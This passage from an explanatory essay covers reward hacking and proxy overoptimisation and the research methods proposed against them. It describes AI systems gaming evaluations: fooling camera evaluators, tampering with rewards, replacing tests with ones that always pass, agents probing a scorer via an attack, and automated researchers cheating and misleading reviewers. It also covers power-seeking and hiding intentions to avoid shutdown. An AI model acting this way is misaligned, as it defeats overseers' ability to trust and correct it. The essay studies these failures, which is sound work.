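They did this in two ways, by picking the best of $n$ answers and by reinforcement learning. To measure how far the optimisation had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the distribution of answers has changed from that of the starting model. For best-of-$n$ it is

$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is about 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 for $n = 60{,}000$. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gold score followed

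$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The starting model's average score is set to zero. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ describes how strongly errors in the proxy reduce them later. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The other curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

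With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-$n$ gives these gold scores:

| $n$ | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The proxy score rises throughout the table, so someone who watches only the proxy can't tell that the true score has peaked. The decline is gentle here, and most of the gain comes from the first 100 answers.

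Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment with $n$ up to 60,000. This makes the formula much more credible than if they had fitted it to all the results afterwards. Results for individual questions can deviate from the formula. For "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge.

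Independent normal errors can't explain the decline, because with them true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length itself. The search then keeps lengthening answers well past the point where length helps.

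Larger proxies and more training data both improved the gold scores. A larger language model started out better and so gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The more capable model therefore did not exploit the proxy faster, although the comparison covered only two sizes. The gold model is only a stand-in for people, so the experiment leaves out any difference between what people choose when labelling and what they really want.

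### Later measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that learn from people's comparisons without training a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these results, which used GPT-4's preferences in place of people's. But a quadratic in $d$, the same shape as the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about equally well, so the exact form of the curve remains uncertain.

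Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with newer and larger models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and they picked the best of up to 8,192 answers. They found that the height of the peak grows roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. A peak exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$ would rise by only 40 percent between 600 comparisons and 300,000.

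Their explanation uses the best-of-$n$ calculation again. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, so at best they can identify the best of those $2M$. If quality is normally distributed, that answer's expected quality is at most $\sqrt{2\ln 2M}$ standard deviations above average. This argument leaves out a real proxy's ability to generalise to answers outside those comparisons.

The growth was still slow when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, though, $\ln M$ fitted almost as well as $\sqrt{\ln M}$. Aouad and colleagues report the height of the peak but not the decline after it, so their work is stronger evidence for a ceiling than for the later fall.

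### Sudden changes

Gao and colleagues' curves are smooth, so a developer who checked the true quality periodically could stop near the peak. But Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found cases in which quality dropped abruptly. They wrote nine flawed objectives for four simulations, which covered road traffic, the response to a Covid epidemic, insulin doses for a diabetic patient and a video game. They trained agents of different sizes by reinforcement learning and recorded both the proxy reward and the true reward. For five of the nine objectives, more capable agents earned lower true reward. In four of those five, the drop came with a sudden change in behaviour.

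In one traffic simulation, an agent controls cars entering a highway from a ramp. The intended goal is a short average journey time, but the objective rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slows the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

Stopping one car can raise the average speed of a group. Suppose ten cars all travel at 20 metres a second after a merge. If one car instead stops on the ramp and the other nine travel at 25, the average rises from 20 to 22.5. The objective improves by an eighth, even though the passengers in the stopped car never arrive.

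Extrapolating from the small networks would not have predicted this, because they merged and the objective seemed to work. In most of the nine cases the proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated, so a strong correlation doesn't prevent the problem either. The correlation is based on behaviour already seen, and a stronger search can find behaviour outside that range.

Pan and colleagues designed the flaws themselves, so five out of nine is weak evidence of how often real objectives fail. Some flaws did no harm. When they rewarded an agent in the video game for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better and also scored more points.

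People also disagree about when a decline counts as reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes using the term only when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under an ordinary starting policy, such as typical human driving. By this definition, no row in the gold-score table shows reward hacking, even after the peak, because every score is still above zero. This is a sensible standard for deciding whether to use a system at all, but someone deciding when to stop optimising needs to know where the peak is.

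### When a proxy can't be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a proxy could be safe however hard a system optimises it. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

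One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe. A plan with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more of those two rooms, so the owner is no worse off even if it skips the kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic isn't safe, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth 2 points to the owner.

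The safe proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy scores the first policy higher (0.6 versus 0.5), but the second has the higher true value (1.5 versus 0.6).

Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system may choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equally good. In every other case, some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. It holds because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy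 takes each action in each situation. If the system can adjust those frequencies slightly in every direction, some adjustment raises one sum and lowers the other, except in the two cases above.

Restricting the choice of policies can change this, but only if the restriction is severe. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal according to the proxy doesn't help, because small adjustments in every direction are still possible. Considering only policies that are nearly free of randomness doesn't help either. But with a finite list of policies, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to the true reward. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find it without knowing the true reward.

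Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition of hackable is very strict. A proxy is hackable if it misranks even one pair of policies, and that pair may include a policy that no search would ever find. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which would score badly as dishwashing. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of safety for nearly all proxies, but it doesn't show that any particular search will go wrong.

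### Leaving out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches a stronger conclusion from stronger assumptions: people value several features of the world, these features all draw on limited resources, and the objective includes only some of them.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four. Attention is limited, so the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The objective counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The starting values here are invented, and no quantity can go below zero:

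| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early changes are good because revenue and engagement start low, and small sacrifices elsewhere improve them a lot. Later, the system gives up more and more diversity and well-being for smaller and smaller gains. It never stops on its own, because losing even the last of the community's well-being doesn't lower its score on the objective.

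Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an objective omits at least one feature, fully optimising it can push the true value below any given level, whichever features it includes. The result requires two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must eventually become impossible or bad, as happens when each feature brings diminishing returns and uses up shared resources. Second, an omitted feature must be able to become bad enough to cause such a loss. In the table, the omitted feature can't fall below zero, so the loss is modest.

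The theorem is about complete optimisation, and the table shows that stopping partway can be better than not starting. In the theorem's model, people can also avoid the loss by updating the objective as the situation changes, as long as the system doesn't change the world too fast or prevent the updates.

### Searching over objects and searching over actions

Some of these conditions barely apply to a search for a mathematical object. When AlphaTensor proposes a scheme, it uses only electricity and computing time, and a bad scheme has no effect until somebody runs it. If the score is wrong, people waste their time or publish a false record.

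A policy that acts in the world changes its surroundings before anyone has judged the result. It can use up things that the objective doesn't mention, as the recommendation system does with users' attention. It can also affect the evaluator. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object and was evaluated through a camera. The robot learned to put itself between the camera and the object in a way that fooled the reward model. Reward tampering occurs when a system interferes with the process that produces its reward, for example by altering a sensor or the computer memory that holds the score.

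The boundary between objects and actions isn't sharp. A computer program is an object until someone runs it, and then it may read or change the evaluator's files. Skalse and colleagues also cite an evolutionary search for an electronic circuit that would produce a regular oscillation. The winning circuit picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own oscillation. Its designers thought they were searching only over circuits, but because they tested the circuits in a room with other equipment, the search could also exploit that equipment.

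In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR concluded in an August report that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scorer worked.

### Keeping options open

A more general argument is that a capable system would tend to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any objective. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

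The argument rests on counting outcomes. Suppose an agent must turn left, which leads to one final outcome, or right, which lets it choose among three others. Each of the four outcomes has a random reward between 0 and 1. Any of the four is equally likely to be the best, so turning right is optimal three times out of four. On average, the left outcome has a reward of 1/2, and the best outcome on the right has a reward of 3/4. If the left outcome is being switched off, and staying on lets the agent choose among 99 others, then staying on is optimal for 99 percent of these random objectives.

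Turner and colleagues define an agent's power, roughly, as the average reward it could obtain over many possible objectives. They prove that when one choice leads to a copy of everything another choice offers, plus more options, the first choice is optimal for most objectives. This applies even to agents without human-like instincts or a desire for power, as long as they look ahead. An agent that cares only about its next reward has no reason to prefer the choice that offers more options later.

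Turner and colleagues list Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell among the critics who think the wider argument treats machines too much like people. The counting argument answers that objection but has its own weaknesses. It gives every outcome an unrelated random reward, and nobody writes objectives like that. An objective that rewards only being switched off makes switching off optimal, and people could deliberately choose objectives closer to that one. The result also concerns optimal policies, which real training rarely produces. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing the system's objective can redirect the system towards different outcomes. That answers the objection about optimality but leaves open which objectives training produces.

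It is even less certain how much harm would follow. Skalse and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had rigorously shown that seeking power makes a slightly wrong objective catastrophic. Aouad and colleagues describe a 2026 paper by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy on a related question. In its model, an agent uses an objective about consequences to choose among a very large number of outcomes, and the result is catastrophic with high probability. The model resembles the best-of-$n$ calculation, in which the danger comes from the number of candidates and the errors in their scores, without any assumption about power.

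## Choosing an objective when no reliable checker exists

Once mathematicians have confirmed that a formal statement matches what they meant, they can accept a proof of it that nobody understands, because a computer checks every step. Most goals have no such checker. If a system proposes a medical treatment or an economic policy that is better than anything people would have thought of, they may be unable to tell that it is better.

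Expert opinion, the obvious substitute for a reliable checker, is another proxy. A search that keeps the proposals an expert rates highest will favour those the expert overrates, just as a search with a noisy timer favours lucky timings. Experts also underrate good ideas, as most Go teachers would have underrated AlphaGo's move 37.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes what could go wrong when AI systems do the research meant to make later AI systems safe. The AI might sabotage the work, or it might fail to find a solution, in which case people would at least know it had failed. The paper's main concern is a third possibility, in which the research looks compelling but contains a serious error that both the people and the AI miss.

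### Learning what people want

Most people find it easier to say which of two results they prefer than to write a formula for what they want. Reward models learn from such choices. A common method gives each result a score $r$ and predicts that people will prefer A to B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If A scores one point higher than B, the model predicts that people will choose A 73 percent of the time. If A scores two points higher, it predicts 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.

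As Gao and colleagues suspected in their experiments, a reward model trained only once becomes unreliable when the search reaches results unlike its training data. Developers can ask people to judge the results the search is now producing and retrain the model on their answers. For the riddle about something full of holes that holds water, the reward model scored a description of a tornado higher than "a sponge". A person shown both answers would almost certainly have chosen the sponge, and retraining on that choice would lower the tornado's score.

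Collecting more comparisons to train a reward model takes people's time. More fundamentally, extra comparisons can't correct the judges' own mistakes. If people tend to choose the more confident of two wrong answers, a reward model trained on more of their choices will learn that tendency more accurately.

### Rewards from measured consequences

Silver and Sutton want rewards to depend less on judgements made before an action is taken. An expert who approves a cake recipe is predicting how the cake will taste, but a person who eats the cake can report how it tasted. Silver and Sutton call a reward based on the eater's report "grounded", because it comes from the consequences of an action. Heart rates, exam results and carbon dioxide levels could also provide grounded rewards.

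No single measurement captures everything a user wants, so they suggest that a neural network could combine several. If the user asks to become fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the combination. With measurements $m_i$, weights $w_i$ and reported satisfaction $S$, a simple version is

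$$\pi_w = \arg\max_\pi \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb E_\pi[m_i], \qquad w^* = \arg\max_w S(\pi_w).$$

The agent finds the policy $\pi_w$ that does best on the weighted measurements, and a slower process searches for the weights that most satisfy the user. For example, if the user complains of exhaustion, the slower process might shift weight from steps to sleep. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning.

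Silver and Sutton sketch this approach but report no experiment with it. They concede that it can't guarantee perfect alignment with what people want, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, thinks the plan would fail with a sufficiently capable agent. An agent rewarded for the steps recorded by a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. One rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner. Including the user's satisfaction in the reward doesn't solve the problem, because the agent could force or manipulate the user into reporting satisfaction. Byrnes believes that adjusting the weights wouldn't solve it either, because every combination would lead a powerful agent to behave dangerously.

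Silver and Sutton's paper offers the partial answer that people can correct a bad reward by trial and error. In the standard example, an agent told to make paperclips uses up all of the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton expect the reward to be changed in response to signs of human concern long before that happens. Silver made the same point in a podcast, but said that he didn't claim to have the answers and that the problem needed an enormous amount of research.

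Byrnes agrees that developers can correct today's systems: they train a system, see what it does, switch it off if necessary and change the reward. He expects this to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for instance by hiding its intentions while it gathers resources.

Researchers found and fixed the exploits in evaluators for mathematics and computer code one by one, which supports him on the first point. This is little evidence about the second, because a circle packing can't resist a change to its evaluator, and nobody has tested the proposal on an agent capable of the planning Byrnes describes. His objection is strong against using this plan for very powerful agents, but much weaker against using it for a fitness app.

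Byrnes raises another problem, which would remain even if the reward were perfect. An agent that plans ahead usually chooses between plans using a learned estimate of future reward, and this estimate can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. KataGo had an exact reward, yet estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent while an attacker was surrounding its stones. A loss at Go can be used to correct the estimate for later games, but a correction would come too late if an agent had already carried out a plan to copy itself to computers outside its developers' control.

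### Treating the written objective as evidence

People often leave something out of an objective because they didn't think of it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) gives the example of Alice, who is programming a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She has only dirt and grass in mind, so her objective includes no penalty for lava. A robot that follows this objective literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

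Their alternative is for the robot to treat Alice's objective as evidence of what she wants. They assume that designers tend to write objectives that work well in the situations they have in mind. If $\tilde w$ stands for the weights Alice wrote down and $w^*$ for the weights that would express what she really wants, then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb E\left[w^*\cdot\phi \mid \tilde w\right]\right).$$

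Here $\phi$ lists the features of a route, such as the number of steps on each type of ground. The average is over the routes a robot following $\tilde w$ would take on Alice's training maps, and $\beta$ describes how good a designer she is. Bayes' rule then converts this into a probability for each possible $w^*$.

The training maps contain no lava, so the lava count is zero on every route and the weight on lava has no effect on the formula. Alice's objective therefore leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

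The robot then chooses the route with the highest worst-case score. Suppose it loses 1 point per step, and crossing lava could change its score by anything from −10 to +10. The direct route takes four steps and crosses lava once, so its worst-case score is −14. A detour of eight steps avoids the lava and scores −8, so the robot takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simple grid world. The training maps contained only dirt (70 percent) and grass (30 percent), while lava covered 5 percent of the test maps. Robots that used the method drove into lava less often than robots that took the objective literally. In a version imitating reward hacking, two sensors agreed about every type of ground in training, but on the test maps one classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. The robot that used the method went to a target that both sensors recognised.

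The method also helped when the robot had no label for lava and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. It did less well when a program first classified every square as dirt, grass or target, because the training routes then depended on those labels. This made it harder for the robot to find weights on the raw measurements that matched the routes, and to estimate the uncertainty in those weights.

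A robot that assumes the worst about anything new will also avoid good things, such as the "giant pot of gold" that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention. This is a serious drawback in a system meant to make discoveries. The robot also has to solve planning problems repeatedly, which is much harder outside a small grid. And the true objective has to be among the possibilities that the robot considers.

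Asking Alice would avoid some of this excess caution. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the system asks its designer to choose between reward functions, and it picks the questions whose answers it expects to be most informative. In the paper's tests, this worked substantially better than the original method. Alice could easily answer a question about lava, but questions are less useful when the designer doesn't know the answer. Most Go teachers, for example, would not have known whether move 37 was good.

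The traffic simulation in which cars stopped on the ramp shows where the approach might help a search system. As long as every car merged, high average speed and short journey times favoured much the same behaviour. Stopping on the ramp scored well on average speed but badly on journey time. A system that evaluated behaviour against both objectives would have detected this conflict, and could have avoided stopping cars there or asked a person what to do.

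### Choosing at random from the best

A flawed objective does less damage if the system doesn't push it to the limit. Jessica Taylor proposed a precise way to hold back, called a quantilizer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation where she worked, describes it in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer works in three steps:

1. Start with a distribution $\gamma$ over actions that people trust, such as how likely a person would be to take each one.
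2. Rank the actions by the objective.
3. Choose at random, in proportion to $\gamma$, from the top fraction $q$.

Restricting the choice to the top fraction makes an action at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $\gamma$. So if $c(a)$ is the harm done by action $a$, and harm is never negative, the expected harm satisfies

$$\mathbb E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb E_\gamma[c].$$

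With $q=0.01$, the expected harm is at most 100 times what it would be if the system imitated people, however badly the objective misjudges the harm. Suppose a person would choose a disastrous action one time in a million, and the flawed objective ranks that action first. A system that always takes the top-ranked action will choose it every time, while the quantilizer will choose it one time in 10,000.

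Keeping the best of $n$ samples from $\gamma$ gives a similar guarantee. The chosen sample can be disastrous only if at least one of the $n$ samples is, so the risk is at most $n$ times the risk of a single sample. A search over few samples is therefore fairly safe when exploits are rare.

The right value of $q$ depends on how common the exploits are. In the earlier example, one candidate in 1,000 triggered a bug worth 100 points. Those candidates make up a tenth of the top 1 percent, so a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ picks one 10 percent of the time. Its choices average a true value of about 1.7, compared with 1.0 for the best of 1,000 candidates. But in the heavy-tailed example, one candidate in 100 had an error of more than 10 points. Such errors would fill nearly all of the top 1 percent, so $q$ would have to be much larger.

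Quantilizers also limit discoveries. Move 37 had an estimated chance of one in 10,000 in human play. If $\gamma$ describes human play, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ would play the move at most 1 percent of the time, even if the objective ranked it first. To play it every time, the system would need $q=0.0001$, and its expected harm could then be up to 10,000 times that of $\gamma$. The limit on how often an action is chosen depends only on $q$ and the action's probability under $\gamma$, so it restricts brilliant and disastrous unusual actions equally.

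MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly when they make repeated choices. If a system makes ten successive choices with $q=0.1$, a harmful sequence can become up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as it would be under $\gamma$. Evolutionary program search has the same difficulty, because each round starts from programs that earlier rounds selected. A quantilizer's safety also depends on $\gamma$, since one that imitates reckless people can be up to $1/q$ times as harmful as they are.

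### Rewarding steps that an overseer can judge

Reinforcement learning normally gives an early action credit for the rewards that follow it. This allows a system to learn long plans, including plans that set up an exploit several steps ahead. *MONA* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a training method that removes this credit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Each action earns only

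$$r^I + r^A,$$

where $r^I$ is its immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. The system can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful.

Byrnes mentions a programming example from the paper, in which a system is rewarded when its code passes a set of tests but can replace the tests with ones that always pass. Suppose the system writes the tests first, then the code, and earns 1 point if the code passes. Its code passes proper tests 60 percent of the time and empty tests every time, so ordinary training favours empty tests, which earn an average of 1 point rather than 0.6. Under MONA, the test-writing step gets no credit for whether the code later passes. If the overseer scores that step 0.8 for proper tests and 0.1 for empty ones, the system learns to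 write proper tests.

The second step can still go wrong, because the system might write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. MONA reduces exploits that take several steps but leaves one-step exploits like this one, which the paper describes as easier to deal with. MONA also gives the system no reason to learn plans that the overseer can't follow, since such plans earn no extra approval.

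MONA would probably have ruled out move 37 if the overseers had been the commentators, who had to judge the move on sight. But Fan Hui saw how the move worked after about ten seconds, so an overseer with time to think might have approved it. Professionals today, after years of studying these programs, would presumably approve many moves that their predecessors would have rejected. An overseer could also use KataGo to evaluate moves, but the system would then be learning from KataGo's evaluations instead of a person's judgement.

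Byrnes finds MONA too limiting because he thinks truly general AI will probably need long-term goals. He also points out that Silver and Sutton see effective strategies that humans don't understand as an advantage, while the MONA team, at the company where Silver then worked, saw them as a danger. Both views can be right, depending on whether the system can game its score. The score in Go is exact, so a baffling move that keeps winning games is a discovery, and MONA is unnecessary. When a system can game its score, a baffling plan that scores well may be an exploit, and people would have trouble recognising a real discovery like move 37 anyway.

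### AI critics and debate

A judge who can't follow a long argument may still be able to check one claim about it. Suppose an AI system submits a 200-page analysis of a drug trial, and a second system, acting as critic, objects that a table on page 112 counts some patients twice. The judge can check that without understanding the rest. In a debate, two systems defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments until the disagreement narrows to a claim the judge can check.

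A critic might have helped with Erdős problem 124. Few people would have searched all three of his papers for a missing condition, but anyone could confirm the omission once somebody pointed it out.

Using AI critics works only if a critic finds the error and the judge recognises it. Suppose two critics each miss 10 percent of serious errors. They will both miss the same error only 1 percent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but the second critic adds nothing if they always miss the same errors. Two systems trained on similar data may well share blind spots, and Bowkis and colleagues worry specifically about errors that both people and AI systems miss. A debater rewarded for winning may also learn to persuade the judge of something false, so the judge's verdict is still a proxy for correctness.

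Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that using some AI systems to help supervise others is unlikely to work for the kind of AI he expects to follow today's language models. He expects trouble partly because people will write the rewards for those systems in code, which can't express an intention as flexibly as ordinary language can.

Researchers can study a related problem with current models by having a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one, as people may one day supervise systems more capable than themselves. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), AI agents searched for better ways to do this, and Anthropic says they outperformed human researchers. The problem suits automated search because researchers can test the stronger model on questions they already have answers to, but people supervising a superhuman system won't have those answers.

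### Automated alignment researchers

AI systems also did much of the judging in a larger study that followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to search for training methods that make language models safer. The study covered ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, agreeing with users who are wrong, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

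Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. In each round, an agent wrote a short paper describing a method and then used it to train a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes. A separate evaluator scored the result. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training had closed:

$$\frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{1-\text{old score}}.$$

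Going from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, closes 75 percent of the gap to 1.0. The objective was the geometric mean of these percentages over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60 percent but the geometric mean is zero. Closing 50 percent on all three gives a geometric mean of 50 percent, so the objective favours methods that help on every benchmark. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

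The agents never saw the test examples. Before each run, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code to make sure the method didn't use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.

| Test | Did the agents optimise for it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five public benchmarks per failure | yes | 26 to 96 percent of the gap closed |
| One hidden benchmark per failure | no | better than the untrained model for all ten failures |
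| Petri, in which an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns | no | better in almost every comparison |
| The same methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | no | the gains on the hidden benchmarks remained |

The range in the first row comes from Anthropic's summary of the study. Petri is the cleanest of the four tests because Chen and colleagues did not use Petri to select anything, whereas they used the hidden benchmark to decide which methods to test further. The variety of benchmarks also seems to have mattered, since the gains did not carry over to other tests when agents optimised for only one.

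For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas on seven of the failures, after working for up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour.

The comparison favors the agents, though. They could try about 150 methods and learn from the results, while the humans had one attempt and no feedback. The best of 150 noisy scores is also somewhat too high, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. For deception, Anthropic's summary compares the 85 percent of the gap closed by Claude with 20 percent for humans, but the human figure is the average of six proposals. According to the same summary, Claude's method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal, which would mean that proposal closed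 roughly 65 to 70 percent of the gap.

Most of the methods were not very original. Of those meant to keep the model from agreeing with users who are wrong, 98 percent trained it on its own better answers, a technique close to one already in the literature. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, benchmark scores were as good or better. On Petri, the novel method did much better on one failure and worse on another.

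Some agents also tried to game the evaluation. An AI monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating in 39 of them. In 26, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents used training data that imitated the benchmarks or tried to mislead the reviewer. Only one of the 39 ranked among the top three attempts for the failure it targeted, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked.

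A count of detected cheating can't show how much the monitor missed. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal plans to cheat, but it warns that this may not be true of future models. The agents, the code reviewer and the model that confirmed the cheating were all versions of the same model, so they may share blind spots.

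In a final experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best solution, which used only about 2,400 training examples, closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the released model. But here the search optimised directly for the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an unseen test. The released model's training also had to cover much more than these ten failures.

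The study is good evidence that a search can improve safety when several independent measurements exist and some of them stay hidden. Chen and colleagues don't claim more than that. An earlier version on Anthropic's blog was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. They did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. Some dangerous failures may also be too new or rare to have a benchmark, which would leave the agents with no score to improve.
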